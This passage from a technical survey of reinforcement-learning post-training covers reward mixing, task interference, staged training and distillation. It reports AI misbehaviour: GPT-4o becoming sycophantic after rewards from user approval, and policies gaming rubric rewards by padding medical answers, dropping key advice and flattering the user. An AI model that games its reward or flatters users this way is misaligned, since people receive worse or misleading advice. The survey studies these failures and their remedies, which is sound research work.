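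- A small share of users tried the model in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor substitute because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just added the same kind of feedback to the reward, so a model trained to earn approval would naturally do well. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

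The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy to its launch evaluations, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, to give hand testing more weight, and to run opt-in trials before some launches. Most of these measures make a bad mixture of rewards easier to notice. OpenAI's first statement also promised to change the signal itself by giving more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

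### Task interference: constraints and creativity

Training with only one type of reward can still damage abilities that the reward doesn't cover. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe a "seesaw effect" between following strict instructions and writing creatively. They built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B separately on two kinds of task. Training on creativity and empathy alone lowered the score by 6.0 points on Collie, which tests writing under tight constraints, and by 5.9 on IFEval. Training on instruction following alone lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2 points.

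These losses don't show how much a combined run would lose. The creativity run had no instruction-following prompts to maintain that ability, whereas a combined run would include them. Huang and colleagues say that joint training often reduced overall performance, but they give figures only for the separate runs.

Their remedy is to train in two stages. The policy first learns to follow instructions, scored by programs and fixed rubrics. It then moves on to creative and social tasks, scored against good reference answers and rubrics written for each prompt. Between stages, the researchers filter the data again, dropping prompts on which responses score very high or very low. With just over 5,000 training examples, the finished model compares with its starting point as follows:

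| Benchmark | Before | After both stages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.8 | 81.9 | +4.1 |
| EQ-Bench3 | 73.4 | 79.6 | +6.2 |
| Collie | 35.8 | 40.3 | +4.5 |
| IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 | −1.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.5 | 81.7 | +4.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.0 | 60.4 | −2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 63.8 | 59.4 | −4.3 |

The staged model kept its gains on both sides of the seesaw, apart from a small loss on IFEval. Huang and colleagues also claim that it avoided interference with general abilities. This holds for the average over five reasoning benchmarks (73.8 before and 73.4 after), but the programming score fell by more than 4 points. They present the schedule as a pragmatic fix rather than a definitive one.

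### What gradients reveal about interference

Each task's *gradient* is the direction in which training on its prompts would push the model's parameters. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when the tasks push the parameters in the same direction, 0 when the directions are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite.

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict in a small hybrid pipeline. A correctness check scored mathematics prompts, a preference model scored chat prompts, and every batch contained both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mathematics and chat gradients often conflicted. With Qwen2.5-7B, the mixed runs did worse than the best single-task models, and even a mixture with 90% mathematics did worse than a run on mathematics alone. Each batch in that mixture held 10% fewer mathematics problems,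 which may explain part of the gap. Each prompt had only one grader, so the losses can't have come from conflicting scores for the same response.

The researchers' remedy builds on an older method called gradient surgery. If the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ have a negative inner product, the training code removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

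It treats $g_2$ in the same way and adds the results. For example, if $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.5,1)$, their inner product is −0.5, and surgery turns them into (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1). The combined step is then (0.8, 1.4) instead of (0.5, 1). Progress on the first task, measured along $g_1$, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, partly because the step is longer. For steps of equal length, surgery increases progress on the first task by about 11% and reduces progress on the second by about 8%, so here it mostly shifts progress towards the task that was making less.

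Cai and colleagues apply this separately to each module of the network, because conflicts often occur in particular modules. The average score over mathematics, chat and instruction following was 4.3 points higher for Llama and 4.5 points higher for Qwen than with ordinary mixed training.

A cosine near zero does not mean that the tasks leave each other alone, however. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn:

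| Ability | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| Mathematics | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| Question answering | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 |

Mathematics scores fell 6.6 points during the question-answering stage and another 2.2 during the creative-writing stage. Yet in a joint run on the same tasks, the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero. These two tasks mostly changed different neurons, but judging by the paper's overlap figures, about two thirds of the neurons most active on one were also among the most active on the other. A small change for one task could therefore disturb computations that the other relied on. The overlap between creative writing and any other task was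 less than half.

The question-answering data came from a multiple-choice set, so a program could presumably check the answers in both mathematics and question answering. The worst interference in this experiment was therefore between two tasks with checkable answers, and creative writing did less damage. The order of the stages may partly explain this, because question answering was the first stage after mathematics and had the most to undo. Still, the result suggests that interference depends more on which computations tasks share than on the type of reward.

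The damage was also fairly easy to reverse. A short return to mathematics training raised the score from 57.7 to 66.0. Without further training, restoring selected parameters to their earlier values, within a budget of 9.8%, recovered 57% of the mathematics accuracy lost after training on question answering.

Other papers give less cause for concern. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) derives a theoretical reason to expect that gradients from different tasks are nearly unrelated in RL and interfere much less than in supervised fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues' cosine similarities are consistent with this, but their scores show that performance can still suffer. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a multi-task model with a mathematics-only model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 64 attempts at each. Multi-task training improved accuracy on 16 problems, lowered it on 11 and left 3 unchanged,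 for a net gain.

Gradient alignment at one moment doesn't guarantee safety either. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), the gradients had a positive cosine in 9 of 16 repetitions of a controlled test, but the next update could still do substantial damage even then. Gradient measurements can help locate interference, but a developer needs the comparison run to establish whether it happened. Small losses, such as Qwen3's in mathematics and code, remain hard to explain without one.

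### Reward hacking: higher rubric scores, worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the clearest demonstration that a policy can earn reward on the wrong criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts, using the usual weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward, and then scored the policy in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

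Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both, so the difference came from the criteria. Without a rubric, the same judge preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of comparisons, and a GPT-5.6 model preferred them in 94%. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case.

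A weighted sum allows this because many easy points can outweigh one important failure. The researchers measured this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point, so only the first edit had an effect clearly larger than noise. An answer could therefore omit the most important advice, mention one more item and still score higher.

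The proposed remedy, *ProRubric*, groups the criteria into broader dimensions, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. A dimension counts only if all its criteria hold. It also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. If the criteria in dimension $k$ hold independently with probabilities $p_j$, improving criterion $i$ changes the expected reward at the rate

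$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = w_k \prod_{j\ne i} p_j$$

where $w_k$ is the dimension's share of the total weight. Suppose three equal criteria share a weight of 0.3. Under a plain sum, each earns at a rate of 0.1. Under joint scoring, if the other two hold with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, the third earns at a rate of only 0.03. If both others always hold, it earns at 0.3. The policy therefore gains little from isolated easy points and a lot from completing a dimension.

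The researchers compared ProRubric with several other changes to the medical run, averaging each over three seeds:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
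| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Every alternative to the weighted sum helped, but changing its weights or shortening the answers hardly did. In medicine, ProRubric did no better than a holistic score, the simpler design that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. In science, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points under the weighted sum. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

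Even the best RL reward left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's score. ProRubric still adds up scores across dimensions, so extra material can earn points, and its answers grew to more than three times their original length. Supervised fine-tuning on responses released with the same dataset did better in medicine, so the prompts and responses were evidently not the source of the problem. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 for appropriateness and had the highest HealthBench score of the 4B models, though it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam.

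In a repeat of the runs, appropriateness under the weighted sum dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, or 3,200 prompts. Even a short training phase, like the 400 steps for which DeepSeek used preference rewards in training R1, may not be short enough for this kind of reward.

### Rubric Dropout and its limits

Another remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), makes the easy points unreliable by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. Every response in a group is scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. The selection changes the next time the prompt comes up.

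Removing criteria at random doesn't change which response has the advantage on average, but it makes some advantages much noisier than others. Let $f$ be the share removed, $w_k$ a criterion's weight and $\delta_k$ how far the response's result on it differs from the group average. Before standardisation, the variance that dropout adds is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one response leads its group by 1 point because of a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. At $f=0.5$, both keep an average lead of 0.5. The standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so training follows the broad improvement more steadily. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

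The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on separate benchmarks. Sonnet wasn't used as the training judge because it costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, the 8B model's HealthBench-Hard score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. If the training judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

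The table gives Sonnet's scores. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600, and ResearchQA tests answers to research questions.

| Model and benchmark | Peak, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropped | Late average, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
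| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria. In all six rows, stopping at the peak would have beaten the late average with dropout. Finding the peak requires the expensive judge, but only for occasional checks. Picking the best of many noisy readings also makes the peak look slightly better than it was.

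Near-duplicate criteria make independent dropout less effective. If three criteria reward tidy organisation, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them together half the time, and it scored higher at every model size. POW3R, which reweights criteria instead of removing them, scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 28.2 for the run without any remedy. This may be because POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

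Sonnet's scores may also understate the damage, because Yang and colleagues had it apply HealthBench's detailed criteria. In the other medical experiment, a strong judge's coverage score rose while appropriateness collapsed. An independent check therefore needs different criteria as well as a different judge.

### Do verifiable rewards restrain hacking of softer ones?

Developers of mixed runs sometimes hope that verifier rewards will stop the policy from exploiting the softer rewards. This is plausible when a verifier scores the same response as the softer grader. Tao and colleagues' experiments support it. With a preference model alone, accuracy collapsed as the reward rose, whereas HERO, which gives the verifier priority, improved accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* reports audits in which sending checkable criteria to programs, and hiding reference values and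 images that could reveal the answer, reduced false positives on bad responses. These audits are evidence of a more accurate reward, but they don't show how the policy treats the criteria left to the judge.

The verifier protects only against the errors it checks for. Once every reply to the refund request is in French and under 150 words, those checks give them all the same score, and a flattering letter that misstates the policy can rank highest because of its tone.

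There is much less reason to expect verifiable prompts to prevent reward hacking on other prompts in the run. GRPO compares a chat reply only with other replies to the same prompt. If the preference model gives flattery an advantage of +1, adding 10,000 mathematics problems to the run leaves that advantage at +1. Mathematics could reduce flattery only through the parameters that the tasks share, and if their gradients are nearly unrelated, it will not do so systematically. Mixing can delay the hacking, because a batch that is half mathematics contains half as many chat prompts. It can also keep the model from forgetting mathematics, which a developer who monitors only mathematics may mistake for a reduction in hacking.

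Several results fit this sceptical view:

- Huang and colleagues saw the policy exploit rubric criteria especially in their early training stages, even though programmatic checks were part of the first stage. They examined responses with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a new check that gives zero to any response that praises the user's question or its own quality. These are the habits that Kimi K2's prescriptive rubrics also forbid. The new check made longer training possible, so the programs alone evidently hadn't been enough.
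- In Cai and colleagues' mixed runs, chat performance stayed below that of the best chat-only model, despite the correctness reward in every batch. Interference could have hidden some benefit, so this counts only weakly against restraint.
- The science rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ask for verifiable content, such as a derivation of a threshold energy, and merely naming the topic earned nothing. Appropriateness still fell, because the policy could earn points with correct material that nobody had asked for. A judge applied these criteria, so the result concerns checkable content and not verifiers as such.
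- OpenAI lists correctness among the considerations behind its reward signals, and GPT-4o's offline evaluations, which include mathematics and coding, generally looked good while the model became sycophantic.

DeepSeek-V3.2's long mixed run is the main example on the other side, but it also changed the general reward from preference scores to rubrics. A cleaner experiment would train two policies on the same number of chat prompts with the same preference model, and give only one of them verifiable prompts as well. People would then rate the chat replies after equal numbers of chat updates, so that a policy with less chat training wouldn't be mistaken for one that exploits the preference model less.

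## One mixed run, successive stages or merged specialists

Mathematics prompts can steady or disturb a policy's chat replies only if the same policy trains on both. Developers have three main ways to arrange this:

- In a *mixed run*, one policy trains on every kind of prompt at once. Scores from different graders feed the same update, so the developer has to make them comparable.
- In *successive stages*, one policy trains on one domain after another. Each stage can use a reward on its own scale, but a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught.
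- With *merged specialists*, several copies of a model each train on one domain. Their rewards never meet, but the developer then has to combine the copies into a single model.

### The case for a mixed run

DeepSeek says the single RL stage of *DeepSeek-V3.2* balances performance across domains and avoids *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old skills during training on new ones. This is plausible, because the model keeps training on the old skills throughout a mixed run, but DeepSeek does not compare it with a staged run on the same prompts.

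DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3.2 before the mixed run, using data generated by specialists it had trained in six domains, such as mathematics and agentic coding. It reports, again without scores, that the fine-tuned model was only marginally worse than the specialists and that the mixed run closed the gap. The mixed run therefore mostly had to preserve and refine skills that the model already had.

Other teams' results have varied. The reasoning stage of *GLM-5* combines mathematics, science, code and tool-assisted reasoning in roughly equal shares, and the team reports stable, significant gains in all four. Every grader in that stage returns a binary score, so the rewards are already on one scale.

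A shared scale isn't always enough. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on building a company's in-house model, describes joint runs on instruction following and function calling, with a verifier for each. In preliminary experiments, joint training consistently made instruction following worse, because the policy improved on the other rewards while following strict constraints less reliably. The team tried different starting checkpoints, data ratios and batching schedules, but in the end trained three separate models and merged their weights.

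### Nemotron-Cascade: one domain at a time

The most detailed evidence on successive stages comes from NVIDIA. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in five RL stages after supervised fine-tuning:

1. RLHF, with a 72-billion-parameter preference model.
2. Instruction following, with rule-based checks.
3. Mathematics, with an answer checker.
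4. Competition programming, where a program must pass every test.
5. Software repair, where the reward measures how closely a patch resembles the human one.

The table shows the 8B model that can answer with or without visible reasoning. Each column gives its scores after one stage.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | RLHF | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
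| Arena-Hard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.5 | 66.8 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 66.5 |

Scores in each domain fell little after that domain's training stage. By the end of training, they had dropped 2.2 points on Arena-Hard, 1.0 on LiveCodeBench, 0.7 on AIME and 0.2 on IFEval. The versions that always reason before answering lost more on Arena-Hard, 4.1 points for the 8B model and 3.6 for the 14B.

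The large exception is the drop of 20.7 points on IFEval during RLHF. Wang and colleagues attribute it to similarities between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's, and to a preference model that rewards qualities at odds with strict constraints. The next stage raised the score above its level before RLHF, but the two rewards still conflicted, and the order of the stages only determined which one prevailed.

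RLHF also raised the LiveCodeBench score by 11.0 points without any programming prompts, more than twice the 4.7-point gain from the programming stage. The researchers attribute this to RLHF making the model less verbose and repetitive, which helps it reason within a limited response length. They had removed mathematics and programming prompts from this stage because the preference model scored answers to them less reliably than a verifier. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

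### Why the stages forgot so little

Wang and colleagues give four reasons:

- The policy writes its own training responses, so old behaviours keep appearing as long as they earn reward.
- RL increases expected reward instead of fitting exact target texts, so it has less cause to overwrite what already works.
- The rewards for different domains overlap, since all of them favour accurate answers and most benefit from less verbosity.
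- The team kept the domains' prompts apart and ordered the stages from general to specialised.

The point about old behaviours is weaker when a stage covers only one domain. A policy that answers only mathematics problems writes no letters, so that stage doesn't reward it for staying polite. The point about overlap between rewards has better support, because the one severe loss occurred where two rewards conflicted on similar prompts.

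The losses in mathematics in Ding and colleagues' experiment show that RL can cause forgetting. Their order of stages was roughly the reverse of NVIDIA's, which could explain part of the difference in results, but the models and data also differed.

Separate stages make it easier to tailor rewards. NVIDIA penalised language mixing differently in three stages. In RLHF, where scores have no fixed range, a response that mixed languages got the lowest score in the batch minus 10. It got −1 in mathematics and 0 in programming, where −1 hurt performance. If every program in a group is either wrong or in mixed languages, a penalty of −1 means that wrong programs in a single language score above the group average and so get a positive advantage.

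Stages don't always avoid combining rewards, though. A rule that checks only length gives full marks to a poor summary of under 300 words, and early runs with such rules alone lowered Arena-Hard scores. For the models that always reason first, the instruction-following stage therefore used a gate:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat s) & \text{if the response meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

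Here $\hat s$ is the preference score, standardised within the group, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. A compliant response gets 1.73 if its preference score is one standard deviation above the group's mean and 1.27 if it is one below. Noncompliant responses get 0.

### A different order three months later

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) runs instruction-following RL before RLHF, an order that had given Wang and colleagues much worse results. Its developers found that instruction-following RL could still harm chat quality, while their new version of RLHF, with a generative reward model, barely affected instruction following. They therefore ran RLHF later so that it could restore chat quality. Wang and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that a stronger generative reward model might ease this conflict. The new result fits that suggestion, although the developers had also changed the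 fine-tuning data and the RL tasks.

The team concludes that the best order of stages depends on the model's behaviour. This is a practical drawback, because a developer who changes the data or a reward may have to search for a good order again.

The new pipeline also includes a mixed stage of about 70 steps, with 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool calling and 15% structured output. The team combined these domains because doing so didn't lower its benchmark scores, and because responses in all three took similar times to generate and check. The team acknowledges that a well-designed order doesn't fully prevent skills from drifting as the number of training environments grows, so it added a distillation step to restore them.

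### On-policy distillation step by step

That step is *on-policy distillation*, which is also how DeepSeek-V4 and several other recent models combine their specialists. The model in training is called the student, and the specialists are its teachers. Training works as follows:

1. The pipeline picks a prompt and the teacher for its domain.
2. The student writes a response.
3. The teacher reads that response and calculates, at each position, how probable it would have considered the student's next token (a word or part of one).
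4. The training code compares the two models' probabilities for each token.
5. The update makes a token more probable if the teacher rated it higher than the student did, and less probable if the teacher rated it lower.

The comparison gives each token $y_t$ its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Suppose the student is writing the refund letter and gives a probability of 0.5 to a word that introduces an invented 30-day limit. If a well-informed teacher gives that word 0.05, its advantage is −2.30. A courteous phrase might begin with a word that the student gives 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, for an advantage of +1.10. Where the models agree, the advantage is 0. GRPO would have given every token in the letter the same advantage.

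*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the distillation method as a one-line change to GRPO, since only the advantage differs. The method also doesn't need a group of responses for comparison. *GLM-5* uses one response per prompt and a batch size of 1,024 for distillation, but a group size of 32 and a batch size of 32 for reasoning RL. If the RL batch size counts prompts, each uses 1,024 responses per step, but distillation covers 32 times as many prompts.

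Developers differ in how much of the teacher's probability distribution they use. The formula above uses only the probability of the token that the student wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while *Micius-Flash* (2026) keeps the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and groups the rest together. *Micius-Flash* also sends each response to only one of four teachers.

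### What distillation removes and what it keeps

Distillation removes the need for a common reward scale. A mathematics teacher may have learned from scores of 0 and 1 and a writing teacher from scores between −10 and 30, but both now supply probabilities. The developer still has to consider weighting, because a teacher that disagrees strongly with the student produces larger updates and the mixture of prompts matters. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the remaining decisions as which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets, and how to handle conflicts between domains.

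Each specialist still needs a well-designed reward, because the student also imitates any bad habits its teacher has learned. When Xiaomi trained the specialists for MiMo-V2-Flash, programs and a judge model scored them on checkable tasks, and a judge with rubrics and reference answers scored them on helpfulness and safety, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

GLM-5's general stage, which supplies one of its teachers, combines rules with outcome reward models and generative reward models. The team found that outcome reward models give steadier scores than generative ones but are easier to exploit. The team also used responses written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

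Some developers add a reward back into the distillation step. By default, Xiaomi adds $\alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$ to each token's advantage, where $A_{\text{outcome}}$ is an ordinary advantage from an outcome reward. The student can then improve beyond its teachers, but choosing the weight $\alpha$ brings back the problem of scale.

### How well the student keeps its teachers' skills

Xiaomi tested the student before and after distillation on twelve benchmarks, along with the best teacher for each. These are seven of them:

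| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.9 | 84.9 (the student itself) | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

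The student matched or beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve. It closed the whole gap with the best teacher in mathematics and programming and nearly 90% of it in software engineering, but only about a third of it on BrowseComp. Its creative writing got worse. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains is therefore too strong.

The writing result suggests a limit of distillation, which protects a skill only if some teacher has it and the prompts call for it. Xiaomi lists specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, reasoning and safety, but not writing, and no teacher wrote better than the student already did. For the later MiMo-V2.5, the teachers included a frozen copy of the student, which *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* describes as an anchor against drift on prompts where the other teachers would mislead the student.

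GLM-5 uses distillation to restore skills forgotten between training stages. The teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages, and the prompts come from those stages' training sets. The team says this works quickly, but its description of the method includes no before-and-after scores.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses its own checkpoints as teachers for distillation, and its mathematics teacher is the checkpoint from before any RL. On Arena-Hard 2.0, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0. RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7 and 71.2 after 160 steps. This comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because the 52 steps don't include the RLHF used to train the RLHF teacher.

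### Controlled comparisons

*To Mix or To Merge* directly compares a mixed run with merged specialists. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained it with verifiers on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. One policy trained on all five domains for 1,000 steps, and five specialists trained on one domain each for 400 steps. The researchers merged the specialists either by combining their weights directly or by on-policy distillation.

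They also had each model judge whether its own solutions were correct after reading the full reasoning. The GPU hours include the specialists' training.

| Model | GPU hours for RL and merging | Average of nine benchmarks | Judging its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | – | 48.0 | 83.3 |
| Mixed run | 10,051 | 61.2 | 58.1 |
| Specialists, weights merged | 15,779 | 61.0 | 82.3 |
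| Specialists, distilled | 17,230 | 61.6 | 81.0 |

The three approaches performed about equally well on the benchmarks, but the mixed run took 58% of the GPU time of the distilled specialists. When the researchers cut the specialists to 200 steps each to make the budgets similar, the mixed run scored 4.15 points higher on average. Weight merging matched the other approaches only with a good merging method, and simply averaging the weights scored only 53.7.

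The mixed run's main weakness was in judging its own reasoning, which would matter in a pipeline like Kimi K2's, where the policy grades its own responses. Scores dropped much less, or not at all, when a model saw only its final answer. In that setting the mixed policy scored 73.9, up from 71.8 after fine-tuning, but the merged models reached about 80.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found no statistically detectable difference between merged specialists and a joint run on the main metric of AppWorld, a benchmark for agents. The specialists all trained on AppWorld tasks, so they differed less from one another than specialists in mathematics and letter writing would.

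Neither experiment tests the hardest case for a hybrid pipeline, in which a verifier and a preference model train the same policy. Their main comparisons also leave out successive stages. NVIDIA reports scores for each stage but no mixed run on the same data for comparison. The available evidence therefore suggests that a mixed run takes less compute when all the rewards are verifiable, but there is much less evidence on other questions.

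### Choosing between them

| | Mixed run | Successive stages | Merged specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scale | Must suit all graders at once | Separate for each stage | Separate for each specialist |
| Forgetting | Old tasks stay in the data | Depends on the order and on reward conflicts | Arises during merging |
| Reward conflict | Each update strikes a compromise | Later rewards tend to prevail | Teachers' habits may conflict |
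| Computation | Lowest in the one direct comparison | No direct comparison | Highest in the one direct comparison |
| Finding the cause of a loss | Needs extra runs | Compare scores before and after each stage | Compare each specialist with the merged model |

A mixed run can also lose time when quick mathematics checks have to wait for slow program tests. NVIDIA took 1,172 seconds to check one batch of programs, and 416 seconds after it let the checks overlap with other work. Training in stages avoids this wait, and specialists can train in parallel.

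Separate training helps most with diagnosis. NVIDIA's table shows that RLHF caused the fall on IFEval. Xiaomi's table shows that the weak BrowseComp result arose in merging, because there was a teacher that did better than the merged model. For creative writing, there was no better teacher. In a mixed run, a score could fall because of any of the other tasks or because of the task's own reward.

A developer who finds a faulty reward may have to repeat the entire run if training was mixed, or the affected stage and every later one if it was done in stages. With specialists, the developer only has to retrain the affected one and distil again. Based on the figures in *To Mix or To Merge*, that would take about 2,600 GPU hours for science and 7,900 for code, compared with 10,051 for a new mixed run.

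## What the technical reports leave out

A developer who suspects a faulty reward can rerun a stage or compare checkpoints. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes, and even the more detailed technical reports omit facts that an outsider would need to rebuild the reward.

The table rates how fully four reports describe the reward for general tasks. "Stated" means an outsider could copy that element fairly closely, "partly" means the developer gives some of the details, and "absent" means it says only that the element exists. "Prompt mixture" means how many prompts of each kind the run used, and "schedule" means when each reward applied and for how long.

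| Report | Reward types | Judge | Preference data | Rubric text | Prompt mixture | Weights | Normalisation | Schedule | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | stated | stated | partly | absent | absent | absent | absent | partly | partly |
| DeepSeek-R1 | stated | stated | stated | partly | partly | partly | stated | stated | stated |
| Kimi K2 | stated | partly | partly | partly | absent | absent | partly | partly | partly |
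| DeepSeek-V3.2 | stated | absent | absent | absent | partly | absent | stated | partly | partly |

Some of these ratings were hard to decide. DeepSeek-R1 gets "partly" for weights because its reward equation has no coefficients, which suggests that every term counts equally, but DeepSeek doesn't report the spread of its two learned scores. A one-point format reward equals two standard deviations of the helpfulness scores in a group if their standard deviation is 0.5, but only a fifth of one if it is 5.

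R1 is the best documented of the four, and DeepSeek disclosed much less about the later V3.2. For R1, it reported the number of preference pairs, how V3 labelled them and when in the run it added preference rewards. For V3.2, it described the reward for general tasks in one sentence and didn't identify the judge model, print any rubrics or explain who writes them. It did report the number of agent environments and prompts for V3.2.

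Newer reports on open-weight models omit other details, such as how DeepSeek rewards good judging in V4 and how the GLM-4.5 team combines the two scores in its holistic RL.

### Small gaps with large effects

Qwen3's judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has public weights, but the technical report doesn't include the prompt the Qwen team gave it. Zhao and colleagues found that this model's errors depend heavily on its prompt, so an outsider who runs the same judge with a different prompt could get a very different reward.

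Without the prompt mixture, readers also cannot test the Qwen team's conjecture that broader training weakened the model's mathematics and programming. A test would have to vary the share of general tasks and keep everything else the same, which requires knowing the original share.

Kimi K2's gap, the unspecified step from the critic's ranking to the numerical reward in the loss, is narrower and easier to put numbers on. Suppose the critic ranks 16 responses without ties and $\tau$ is 0.5 (the same invented value as before). Under three plausible conversions, the loss would set these targets for the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one:

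| Conversion | Best response | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 2.72 | 2.38 | 0.37 |
| 1 for the top half, 0 for the rest | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 1 for the winner, 0 for the rest | 6.52 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

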